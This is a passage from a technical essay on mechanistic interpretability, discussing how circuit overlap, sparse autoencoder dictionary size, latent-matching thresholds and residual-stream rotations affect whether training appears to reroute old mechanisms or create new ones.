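As reported earlier, 90% sparse models trained from different random seeds had a head overlap of about 0.95 under the fixed rule. That figure looks suspicious because heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so there is no reason to expect independently trained models to use the same head numbers. Low overlap between separately trained models also does not show that their mechanisms differ, because head 3 in one may do the same job as head 90 in the other. A fine-tuned model keeps the original's head numbering,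 which removes this problem, but ties can still distort the comparison.

Sheng and Fu also extracted circuits twice from the same trained model, changing only the random seed of the extraction. They grouped connections by layer, by component type and by whether the components also appeared in the single-rule circuits. The top ten groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, so even circuits from an unchanged network do not match perfectly. Random selection from the candidate groups gives an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77 in the 75% sparse model, presumably because there are few groups to choose from, and about 0.60 in the dense model. An overlap of 0.78 is therefore weak evidence of a repeatable circuit in the sparse model and better evidence in the dense model.

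The overlap of these groups between the dense and sparse models was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random selection weighted by score. Circuit size was much more repeatable. The share of available units in the compact circuit differed by about 0.01 or less, on average, between two extractions, but two circuits of the same size can consist of different components.

### Components outside the single-rule circuits

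The extra components in the opening example of the two analysts have a precise definition. Let C be the circuit for a composed task, and let A₁ and A₂ be the circuits for the single-rule tasks that make it up. Then

bridge fraction = |C \ (A₁ ∪ A₂)| / |C|

This is the share of the composed circuit's nodes that belong to neither single-rule circuit. Sheng and Fu call these nodes "bridge nodes" and average the share over five composed tasks.

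They started reinforcement learning from three kinds of supervised model. One was trained only on single-rule proofs, one only on composed proofs, and the third on a curriculum that began with single-rule proofs and gradually mixed in composed ones. Reinforcement learning used only composed proofs in every case. They ran the experiment with two training distributions, one with moderate variation in problem format and the other with extensive variation.

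| Format variety | Starting model | Accuracy on composed proofs, before → after | Bridge fraction | Share of all units in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Curriculum | 43.8% → 68.5% | 0.343 | 0.514 |
| Moderate | Composed only | 36.4% → 50.6% | 0.021 | 0.721 |
| Moderate | Single-rule only | not reported → 4.3% | 0.054 | 0.773 |
| Extensive | Curriculum | 46.7% → 78.0% | 0.161 | 0.674 |
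| Extensive | Composed only | 39.7% → 57.8% | 0.028 | 0.710 |
| Extensive | Single-rule only | not reported → 5.6% | 0.023 | 0.776 |

The two curriculum models gained the most, 24.6 and 31.3 percentage points, and had the largest bridge fractions. Otherwise, gains and bridge fractions were only loosely related. The curriculum model that gained more had the smaller bridge fraction of the two, and the models that started from composed proofs gained 14 and 18 points with almost no bridge nodes. Sheng and Fu treat the association as a direction rather than a measured effect because it rests on two conditions.

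Circuit size also complicates the comparison, because these circuits contain between half and three-quarters of all available units. If the single-rule circuits were as large as the composed ones and their units were chosen at random, two circuits that each covered 51% of the units would together leave 24% uncovered, while two that each covered 77% would leave only 5%. Smaller circuits would therefore produce a larger bridge fraction even if the mechanism were the same. The curriculum figures are higher than this calculation predicts (0.343 against 0.24, and 0.161 against 0.11), so size is probably not the whole explanation.

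Sheng and Fu switched off the bridge nodes of a 75% sparse model after reinforcement learning by replacing the nodes' activations with average values. Accuracy on the composed tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks was 99.5% or above. The model lost 68 points on "(p or q) or r" but only 7 on "(p and q) or r".

This experiment used one training seed and a narrower training distribution, so it did not test the models in the table. It also scored each token with the correct preceding tokens supplied, which is easier than writing the whole proof step. In the dense counterpart, removing more than 54,000 bridge nodes, about two-thirds of the candidate units, left accuracy on "(p or q) or r" unchanged at 30%.

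Sheng and Fu also ablated equal numbers of bridge and non-bridge nodes, matched by type, layer and selection score. To measure how selective each set was, they subtracted the average drop on the single-rule tasks from the drop on the composed task. In the sparse model, bridge nodes were more selective on three tasks, by 12 to 17 points. There was no clear difference on "(p and q) or r", and non-bridge nodes were more selective on "(p or q) and r", by 11 points.

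Supervised models trained without reinforcement learning also had bridge nodes. In one 75% sparse model, removing these nodes cut accuracy on "(p and q) and r" from 99.5% to zero but left accuracy on the single-rule tasks at 100%. A bridge node can therefore be essential to composition even if reinforcement learning did not create it.

### Why a bridge neuron need not be a new feature

Suppose the network represents an old feature, "this goal is an *and*", along the direction (0.8, 0.6) across two neurons. A later component reads along the same direction and fires when the reading exceeds 0.5. On a single-rule problem, the neurons contribute 0.64 and 0.36 to the reading, for a total of 1. The first neuron's contribution exceeds 0.5 by itself, so a search for a small sufficient circuit drops the second neuron.

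On a composed problem, another feature overlaps with this one and lowers the reading by 0.3. The first neuron alone now gives a reading of 0.34, which is too low, while both neurons together give 0.7. The search therefore keeps both, and the second neuron becomes a bridge neuron even though it carries the old feature exactly as before.

Training can also change how much each neuron contributes to a feature. Suppose it rotates the feature's direction, and the component that reads it, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron now contributes 0.36 and the second 0.64, so the single-rule circuit contains the second neuron instead of the first. Comparing neurons shows that one replaced the other, but comparing features would probably show no change, because the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

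The opposite error, missing a real change, is just as easy to make. A neuron that responds to several features can stay in the circuit while training adds another feature to it, and the comparison then shows only that the same neuron is still there.

Telling these cases apart requires a feature-level analysis, which Sheng and Fu did not run. Park and colleagues studied circuits of sparse features as well as circuits of heads. They report that distillation made attention in the first layer more important and strengthened computation in the middle and later layers. This result shows where activity grew, but not whether the extra heads carry new features, and it does not cover bridge neurons.

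### When sharing components means little

A high overlap before and after training is informative only if unrelated circuits overlap less. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this across six tasks and five models, partly with the edge-scoring method that Wang and colleagues used. In a typical single-example circuit of heads and MLP blocks, 88.6% of the parts were also in the task's common circuit. But switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than switching off another task's circuit did.

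With this method, circuits for two different tasks shared most of their parts, especially the MLP blocks, and had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. When Li and Subramani extracted circuits for the same task with two different scoring methods, the index was only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. High node overlap after fine-tuning may only mean that the same general-purpose blocks appear in every circuit. A study of fine-tuning therefore needs the overlap with an unrelated task's circuit as a baseline.

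Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks but less consistent. A typical single-example circuit drew only 3.9% of its neurons from the common circuit. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits of features also fail to be both consistent and specific.

They then followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints, through its pretraining. Agreement between the circuits of different examples was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined afterwards. This measure compares examples at the same checkpoint, so it does not show whether later checkpoints kept the earlier circuit. However, circuits from two checkpoints can overlap less just because the later one varies more from example to example. The model's accuracy was also near chance for most of the run, which makes it hard to say what the early circuits were doing.

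In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared how much of a circuit remains after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. They adapted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to science questions, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, and extracted circuits of attention heads at each stage. The circuit contained about 52% of the original circuit's heads after supervised fine-tuning and about 68% after reinforcement learning.

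These circuits are also large. The supervised model's circuit includes 46% of all heads, so a random set of the same size would contain, on average, 46% of the original circuit. For the model after reinforcement learning, the figure is 51%. Overlap with the original circuit exceeds chance by 6 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 17 points after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning still preserves more of the circuit, but the supervised result is close to chance.

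"Preserved" is also an odd word for the 68% overlap. The reinforcement learning began from the supervised model, so some heads must have left the circuit and come back, unless the difference is extraction noise. Rojas Nunez and colleagues extracted the circuits on chemistry questions, so they measured the overlap on the new task, not on the older abilities whose loss they set out to explain.

### Moving parts between checkpoints

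Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, moved weights and attention patterns between checkpoints and observed the resulting behaviour, relying less on matching extracted circuits. They studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In three of the five models they tested, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

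Gupta and colleagues copied these heads' query and output weights from the pretrained model into the finished assistant. This should have removed cue-following if post-training had built it into the heads, but the assistant's behaviour barely changed. Most pretrained models already followed cues in plain text. Fine-tuning one of them on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a cue, made it follow cues in chat format as readily as the fully fine-tuned model.

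They also examined the last stage of training, in which reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues. For both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, they took the checkpoints from before and after this stage and ran each with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. The swap moved the strength of the cue effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

The first controls for Tulu failed the standard that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance. Some random sets of six layers moved the effect just as far, but these sets included the layer with the main head that passes the cue on. New random sets that avoided the relevant layers all moved the effect by less than 30%.

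This experiment is stronger evidence for rerouting than an overlap score because it tests what the old heads do in the new model. But a copied head still receives its input from the new model's other layers. Those layers may pass the old features along more strongly, or they may have learned a new feature that changes where the heads attend. Swapping attention patterns would change the behaviour in either case, so the experiment supports rerouting at the level of heads but doesn't show whether the features are old or new.

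### Splitting the weights themselves

An analyst can also look for units in the weights without assuming that each unit is a head or a neuron. Parameter decomposition, which Goodfire used in the German experiment, does this by expressing each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part is typically of rank one, so it reads along one direction and writes along another. On any one input, the network should behave almost as before when only a few parts are active. A part can involve many neurons and share each of them with many other parts.

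The German experiment is good evidence that one part matters for German, but it could not have revealed a new mechanism, because training could change only that part's strength. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the weights in ways that rescaling the old parts cannot reproduce. The analyst then has to either label the remaining change as new or decompose the new weights from scratch and match the resulting parts to the old ones, much as with dictionaries.

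The requirement that the parts add up does not make them unique. Take a layer that copies the two inputs of the blue-square network, x₁ for blue and x₂ for square, to its output. One decomposition has a part that copies x₁ and a part that copies x₂. Another has a part that reads x₁ − x₂ and writes (1, 0), and a part that reads x₂ and writes (1, 1). Both add up to the same matrix:

(x₁ − x₂)(1, 0) + x₂(1, 1) = (x₁, x₂)

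Both decompositions need one part for a blue circle. For a blue square, the first needs two parts and the second needs one, and for a red square these numbers are reversed. If the goal is to use as few parts as possible on average, the second is better whenever the data have more blue squares than red ones. The analyst's choice of data can therefore replace the part for "square" with one for "blue square", as it did for the SAE.

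Splitting the weights into linear parts has one advantage over an SAE, which can have a third entry for blue squares alongside those for blue and square. No linear part can serve only blue squares, because a part that outputs nothing for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also output nothing for their sum, (1, 1), which is the blue square.

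## Choosing the dictionary size and the matching threshold

Whether an SAE gives blue squares their own latent depends largely on how many latents the analyst chooses. The analyst also has to decide how similar two latents must be to count as the same one. Changing either setting can change the conclusion from rerouting to a new mechanism, even though neither network has changed.

### Splitting and composition

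In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they fitted dictionaries of different sizes to the same one-layer transformer. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64 text of every kind. In the one with 4,096, three latents responded to base64. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. The third latent's pattern wasn't obvious at first, and the clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

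These distinctions correspond to differences in the model's predictions. For example, the digit latent raises the probability that the next token is a digit less than the letter latent does, because two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a lone digit is usually followed by something else. But all of these latents came from the same transformer. An analyst who used 512 latents before some extra training and 4,096 after it would find three base64 latents in place of one, and could easily conclude that the training had caused the change.

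Feature composition gives one latent to a combination of features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two to describe a picture. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one to describe a picture. It then has no latent for "blue" alone.

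Bricken and colleagues found that latents both split and merge as the dictionary grows, so the relations between latents at different dictionary sizes do not form a strict tree. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give coarser summaries of it. On that view, the narrowest latents are the true ones, but if composition is common, many of them are mixtures.

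### Why the sparsity penalty favours combinations

In the blue-square network, the composed latent lowered the penalty because one coefficient of √2 replaced two that added up to 2. More generally, let the two parents have directions d₁ and d₂ of length one, with cosine similarity g, and suppose that both are active with value 1. The composed latent points along d₁ + d₂, and its coefficient is the length of that sum, √(2 + 2g). It therefore lowers the penalty by

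λ(2 − √(2 + 2g))

Using one composed latent in place of its two parents reduces the sparsity penalty by about 0.59λ when the parents are orthogonal, and by λ when their cosine similarity g is −0.5, as in the triangle. In a TopK SAE, it instead frees one of the k places for another latent.

However, giving each combination of features its own latent uses up dictionary entries. A network with *a* colours and *b* shapes needs *a* + *b* latents to represent the features separately, or *a* × *b* to represent their combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents is too small for the nine combinations, but a dictionary of nine can hold them all, and the loss is then lower.

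The same saving encourages splitting. If a base64 letter activates one direction shared by all base64 text and another for letters, a single latent for "base64 letter" can replace two. Splitting also improves reconstruction, because a dictionary with only one base64 latent loses the difference between letters and digits. The pressure towards more latents can be strong. Shi and colleagues cite a distribution on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents have a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two.

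The argument for composition depends on blue and square being active in a fixed proportion. Suppose a picture has a square value of 1 and a blue value of 0.5. Compared with two separate latents, a single latent made of equal parts of both reduces the penalty by about 0.44λ but leaves a squared error of 0.125, so the separate latents are better if λ is small.

### Absorption

A latent can also keep its apparent meaning but stop firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues called this problem "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It arises when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

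With separate latents for the two features, the word "short" activates both, and their coefficients add up to 2 if the directions are orthogonal. If the "short" latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, that latent can activate alone with a coefficient of √2, while the "starts with S" latent stays inactive. This needs no extra dictionary entries. Likewise, in the earlier example where every square was blue, the latent for blue was inactive on blue squares.

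Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature fire only when another, more common feature did. The more common feature's latent stopped firing whenever both features were present, and the rarer feature's latent represented both directions.

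In the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent looked like a reliable detector of words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing the "starts with S" component from the latent beforehand largely eliminated the damage.

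Every language-model SAE tested showed some absorption, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Shi and colleagues report mean rates of up to about 0.35. The rate probably rises with size because larger dictionaries have more specific latents. A dictionary with no latent for "short", for example, has nothing to absorb the feature for the word's first letter.

Absorption can mislead an analyst who matches latents by direction alone. The "starts with S" latent may point the same way in both dictionaries, so the analyst counts it as unchanged, even though in the larger one it no longer fires on "short". The circuit that spells "short" then appears to begin at a different latent. Comparing which inputs activate each latent would reveal that the "starts with S" latent has changed.

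### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues asked whether the latents in a larger dictionary are only finer versions of those in a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and used two published SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Using a method called SAE stitching, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the effect on reconstruction error.

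If adding a latent to the smaller dictionary reduces the error, the latent supplies information that dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If adding it increases the error, the combined dictionary represents something twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent and insert it only after removing its counterparts from the smaller dictionary.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the latents were sorted by cosine similarity. A latent in the larger dictionary counts as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one is below a threshold. The threshold was set where adding latents generally stopped helping, which was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

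Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a cosine similarity of around 0.3. Adding all the latents at or below the similarity threshold to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half the improvement the larger dictionary achieves. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping the rest in groups.

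The swaps are harder to interpret. They almost always reduced the number of active latents, as expected from the sparsity argument. According to the main text, they also improved reconstruction on average, but according to an appendix caption, they generally made it worse. Both can be true if a few swaps improved it a lot. Some of the swapped latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as composition would produce.

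Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but not that a network has gained a feature, because every GPT-2 dictionary in the experiment describes the same frozen layer. An analyst who compared a dictionary of 768 latents from before training with one of 1,536 from after it could report that 43% of the latents were new even if training had not changed the network.

### Taking latents apart

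Leask and colleagues tested for composition more directly by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on the network's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction in a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents.

The meta-SAE rebuilt the latent for "Albert Einstein" from meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To test whether such lists were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing their directions with the nearest ones from such an SAE made the reconstruction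 only slightly worse.

This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries share simpler components. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and one with a different size or sparsity could split the Einstein latent differently. A later component can also read a direction as a whole even when that direction is a sum of simpler ones, as the elephant-fact circuit does in Bushnaq's thought experiment. The meta-SAE's decomposition doesn't take those later components into account, so it can't show whether the network uses the Einstein latent as one feature or six.

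### Where the threshold falls

The cosine similarity between a composed latent and its parents follows from the lengths already given. The dot product of d₁ with d₁ + d₂ is 1 + g, and dividing by the length of the sum gives

(1 + g) / √(2 + 2g) = √((1 + g) / 2)

A composed latent has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each parent when the parents are orthogonal, and 0.5 when the parents' own cosine similarity is g = −0.5, as with two arrows of the triangle. Under the GPT-2 threshold of 0.7, the latent with orthogonal parents counts as old and the other counts as new. Under the Gemma threshold of 0.4, both count as old.

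The orthogonal case only just passes. Rearranging the formula shows that an equal mixture matches its parents at a threshold θ when g is at least 2θ² − 1, which is −0.02 for a threshold of 0.7. Random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream have cosine similarities with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.036. About three in ten random pairs would therefore fall below −0.02, and their combinations would count as new while the rest counted as old, although this difference has nothing to do with what the network computes.

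A latent that mixes n orthogonal parents in equal parts has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each. With three parents, the similarity is 0.577, so the latent counts as new at a matching threshold of 0.7 but old at 0.4. At 0.4, a latent needs at least seven such parents to count as new.

If a latent combines two orthogonal parents in the ratio 3 to 4, its cosine similarities with them are 0.6 and 0.8. Whatever the ratio, the larger similarity is at least 0.707, so a threshold of 0.7 classifies every mixture of two orthogonal features as old.

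The result also depends on the rule for pairing latents. Leask and colleagues let any number of latents match the same counterpart, whereas a one-to-one rule allows each old latent only one partner. Suppose the old dictionary contains "blue" and "square", and the new one contains "blue", "square" and "blue square". Under a one-to-one rule, the new "blue" and "square" are paired with the old ones, so "blue square" has no partner at any threshold.

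### One change, several verdicts

Adding patterns to the example shows the effects of dictionary size and matching threshold together. Each picture now has a colour, a shape and a pattern, which is plain, striped or dotted. The hidden layer represents the nine properties as orthogonal directions. Training does not change this layer, but it changes one output neuron that never fired before so that it fires only on striped blue squares.

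A dictionary of nine latents can describe the hidden layer with one latent for each property. A dictionary of 12 can use nine latents for the colour-and-shape combinations and three for the patterns, and a dictionary of 27 can use one for each combination of colour, shape and pattern. All three reconstruct the activations exactly, but their coefficients on each picture add up to 3, 2.41 and 1.73 respectively. In the table, several latents can match the same counterpart, and the change counts as a new mechanism if any latent that drives the neuron has no match.

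| Latents before → after | Latents that drive the neuron | Highest cosine similarity with an earlier latent | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 → 9 | striped, blue, square | 1 for each | rerouting | rerouting | rerouting |
| 9 → 12 | striped, blue square | 1 and 0.707 | rerouting | rerouting | new mechanism |
| 9 → 27 | striped blue square | 0.577 | rerouting | new mechanism | new mechanism |
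| 12 → 27 | striped blue square | 0.816 | rerouting | rerouting | rerouting |
| 27 → 27 | striped blue square | 1 | rerouting | rerouting | rerouting |
| 27 → 9 | striped, blue, square | 0.577 for each | rerouting | new mechanism | new mechanism |

The last row has the simplest possible latents after training, but they still count as new at 0.7 because the earlier dictionary had only combinations of them. The rows with equal sizes agree at every threshold because the example assumes that the SAE returns the same dictionary each time. Real dictionaries vary a little. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, they found that 94% of latents had a match at 0.7.

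### Whether lost features return

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that dictionaries do more than fragment as they grow. If fragmenting were all they did, no size would be a natural place to stop. The paper assumes that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of atomic features, and proves that, under certain conditions, a growing dictionary recovers the most common atoms and keeps them as it adds rarer ones.

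The proof holds only if feature strengths vary freely and the limit on active latents suits the network. It therefore does not contradict the nine-latent dictionary of colours and shapes, where blue and square are always equally strong. The dispute is partly about whether feature strengths in real networks vary freely.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match at a threshold of 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. The researchers matched latents one to one, so several fragments of the same latent could not all count as matches for it.

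A broad feature might vanish and come back as the dictionary grows, because an SAE combines features when it has too few latents to learn each one separately. Suppose the features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for these features, the SAE learns a mixture that fires for every pet. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires for all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately, and "pet" returns.

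A latent for texts beginning with "a" followed this pattern. Peng and colleagues measured how often it fired on four groups of these texts, those beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With a dictionary of 512 latents, it fired on at least 88% of each group. With 2,048, it fired on all of the "ah" group but only 24% to 39% of each of the others. With 131,072, it fired on at least 93% of each group.

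However, they had allowed 32 active latents in the smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They infer that an overly strict sparsity limit may be the main cause of splitting. An analyst who reports only a dictionary's size therefore omits a setting that affects the verdict, the number of active latents.

This is the best evidence so far that many latents do not depend on dictionary size. It does not yet cover these circuits, because Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings and name residual streams as a next step. They also checked whether a small dictionary's latents reappear in larger ones, but a claim about a new mechanism is about latents that have no predecessor. Even if every latent in a dictionary of 4,096 had a one-to-one match in a dictionary of 131,072, about 97% of the larger dictionary's latents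 would be unmatched.

The overlap between two dictionaries also depends on the text used to fit them. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of equal size on different collections of text, any two shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. An analyst who fits the second dictionary to text from the new task should expect many unmatched latents even if the model has not changed.

### Nested dictionaries, families and choice by task

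One response is to train several sizes together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a nested dictionary, in which the first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on. Leaving aside terms that keep latents active, the loss is

L = Σⱼ ‖x − x̂₁:ₘⱼ‖²

where x̂₁:ₘⱼ is the reconstruction from the first mⱼ latents. This discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" belongs to the smallest dictionary and "short" only to a larger one. On the word "short", the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 2 if the "starts with S" latent is silent and 1 if it fires. Silence therefore costs 1. With the sparsity penalty of an ordinary SAE, it would save only 0.59λ.

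A nested dictionary lets the analyst compare two networks at several levels of detail, but the analyst still has to choose the levels. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents in every run or at every sparsity level. Shi and colleagues describe how very small dictionaries merge separate features to reduce reconstruction error, and the smallest levels of a nested dictionary presumably do this too.

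Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This works when the task has a score for comparing them. In their tests on other researchers' benchmarks, the effect of size on detecting a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, varied by dataset. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which compares models that outline structures in medical images, tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the width of the layer and chose 16 as the best compromise between accurate reconstruction and interpretable, active latents. But no score measures whether a change is really rerouting. An analyst can at least fix the size, the sparsity and the threshold before seeing the comparison, and use the same settings for both networks.

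Grouping latents into families avoids some false alarms. Leask and colleagues linked any two latents, one from each dictionary, whose cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, and treated each connected group as one family. If the three base64 latents all link to the old one, the family existed before training, so the analyst does not report three new features.

But families can grow too large to be useful. At a threshold of 0.7, "blue" links to "blue square", which links to "square", which links to "red square". Links like these put all six colour and shape latents and their nine combinations in one family, so none of them can count as new. At 0.71, every link breaks and each of the fifteen latents becomes its own family. Bricken and colleagues used a cut-off of about 0.4 on a different measure, the similarity of activations, and chose it partly to keep the graph small enough to draw.

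The most informative check is to repeat the whole comparison at several dictionary sizes and matching thresholds and report every result. Few published studies appear to do this. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured drift from fine-tuning at three dictionary sizes and found broadly similar patterns, but did not test whether a conclusion of rerouting or of a new mechanism would change with the size.

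## Aligning rotated activation spaces before matching directions

A matching threshold is only meaningful if both dictionaries use the same coordinates. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so training can rotate the whole activation space without changing the computation. Every latent may then fail to match its old counterpart, as if training had replaced them all. The usual fix is to rotate one model's activations onto the other's before comparing directions. This corrects a rotation of the whole space, but it can't undo a change in the angle between two features, and it can make such a change look smaller than it is.

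### Why the whole space can turn

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a space without changing any length or angle. To rotate the residual stream, the analyst multiplies the output weights of everything that writes to it by Q, including the token embedding, so that each activation h becomes Qh. A component that reads the stream through weights W then needs the weights WQᵀ. Because QᵀQ is the identity,

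(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh

Every head, every neuron and the output layer still receive the same numbers after the rotation. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes this symmetry for transformers and most other architectures. The rotation also preserves connections between latents. If a decoder direction d becomes Qd and a later encoder direction e becomes Qe, their dot product is still e · d, even though Qd may not resemble d at all.

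Transformers also normalise the stream before each block reads it, which complicates the symmetry slightly. One common method, RMSNorm, divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotation doesn't change that number, because it depends only on the activation's length. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains tie the computation to the axes, but the analyst can multiply them into the next block's input weights and rotate freely again. LayerNorm, another common method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and the analyst can build that subtraction into the weights that write to the stream.

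Training does not necessarily use the freedom to rotate. Rotating the whole stream leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the rotation, and plain gradient descent never takes a step purely in that direction. Two networks that start as rotated copies of each other stay rotated copies if they are trained on the same data in the same order.

Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, behaves differently because it scales the step for each weight separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) points out that reordering the axes or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, but a general rotation does. In one matrix-fitting test, such a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while gradient descent gave the same solution to within rounding error.

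It is unclear how strongly Adam fixes the axes of a real model. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse with Adam after a random rotation of its parameters. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found almost no effect for ResNet-50, an image classifier. Both experiments rotated the parameters, which differs from rotating the residual stream.

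The starting weights matter more for most comparisons. Gaussian starting values favour no axes, although *Do Words Matter?* (2026) notes that uniform ones are not exactly neutral. Two models that start from different random seeds are therefore unlikely to share coordinates. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's coordinates, and short fine-tuning usually shifts the activations only a little. Long training runs fall between these two cases.

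### When one feature turns

One feature direction can also rotate while the others stay fixed. The Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between all pairs of feature directions, distinguishes this from a rotation of the whole space. Rotating the whole space by Q leaves every entry unchanged, because (Qdᵢ) · (Qdⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ. Rotating one feature changes its inner products with the others, and no rotation of the whole space can restore them.

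In the blue-square layer, blue lies along (1, 0) and square along (0, 1). If training turns blue by an angle t towards square, to (cos t, sin t), and leaves square unchanged, the inner product of the two features rises from 0 to sin t.

If an analyst keeps the old dictionary and shows the new network a blue circle, the old blue latent has an activation of cos t and the old square latent has an activation of sin t. At t = 30 degrees, these are 0.87 and 0.5. The square latent fires although the picture contains no square, so it seems to have become part of the circuit for blue.

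A second analyst refits the dictionary and matches latents one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The refitted blue latent has a cosine similarity of cos t with the old one, so the two no longer match once t exceeds about 45.6 degrees.

| Turn | Old blue latent on a blue circle | Old square latent on a blue circle | Refitted blue latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | same feature |
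| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | same feature |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | same feature |
| 46° | 0.69 | 0.72 | new feature |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | new feature |

With the old dictionary, the change looks like rerouting at every angle, because an existing latent appears to have gained a role. With the new dictionary, nothing appears to change up to 45 degrees, but from 46 degrees there appears to be a new mechanism. If the second analyst allowed several latents to share a counterpart, the blue latent at 60 degrees would match the old *square* latent with a similarity of 0.87, so the old blue latent would seem to have disappeared and the square latent would seem to have split in two.

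Whether square has really joined the circuit depends on what reads the activation. Suppose a later neuron used to read along (1, 0), but its reading direction rotated with the blue direction and is now (cos t, sin t). It still receives 1 from a blue circle. In the old dictionary, cos²t of that input comes through the blue latent and sin²t through the square latent. At 30 degrees, these contributions are 0.75 and 0.25. At the same angle, the neuron also receives 0.5 from a red square, up from 0, so it now responds to squares.

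The neuron could instead have kept its old direction and grown stronger, reading along (1/cos t, 0). It would then receive 1 from blue and still nothing from square. The old square latent would fire on blue circles as before, but its connection to the neuron would be zero. The list of active latents is the same in both cases, so the analyst also has to check the connections.

A rotation of the whole space by 30 degrees would produce the same readings on a blue circle, 0.87 and 0.5. It would also move the square direction to (−0.5, 0.87), still at right angles to the new blue direction. One feature's readings therefore can't show whether the whole space turned or only blue did. The inner product of the two new directions is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

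### Fitting the rotation

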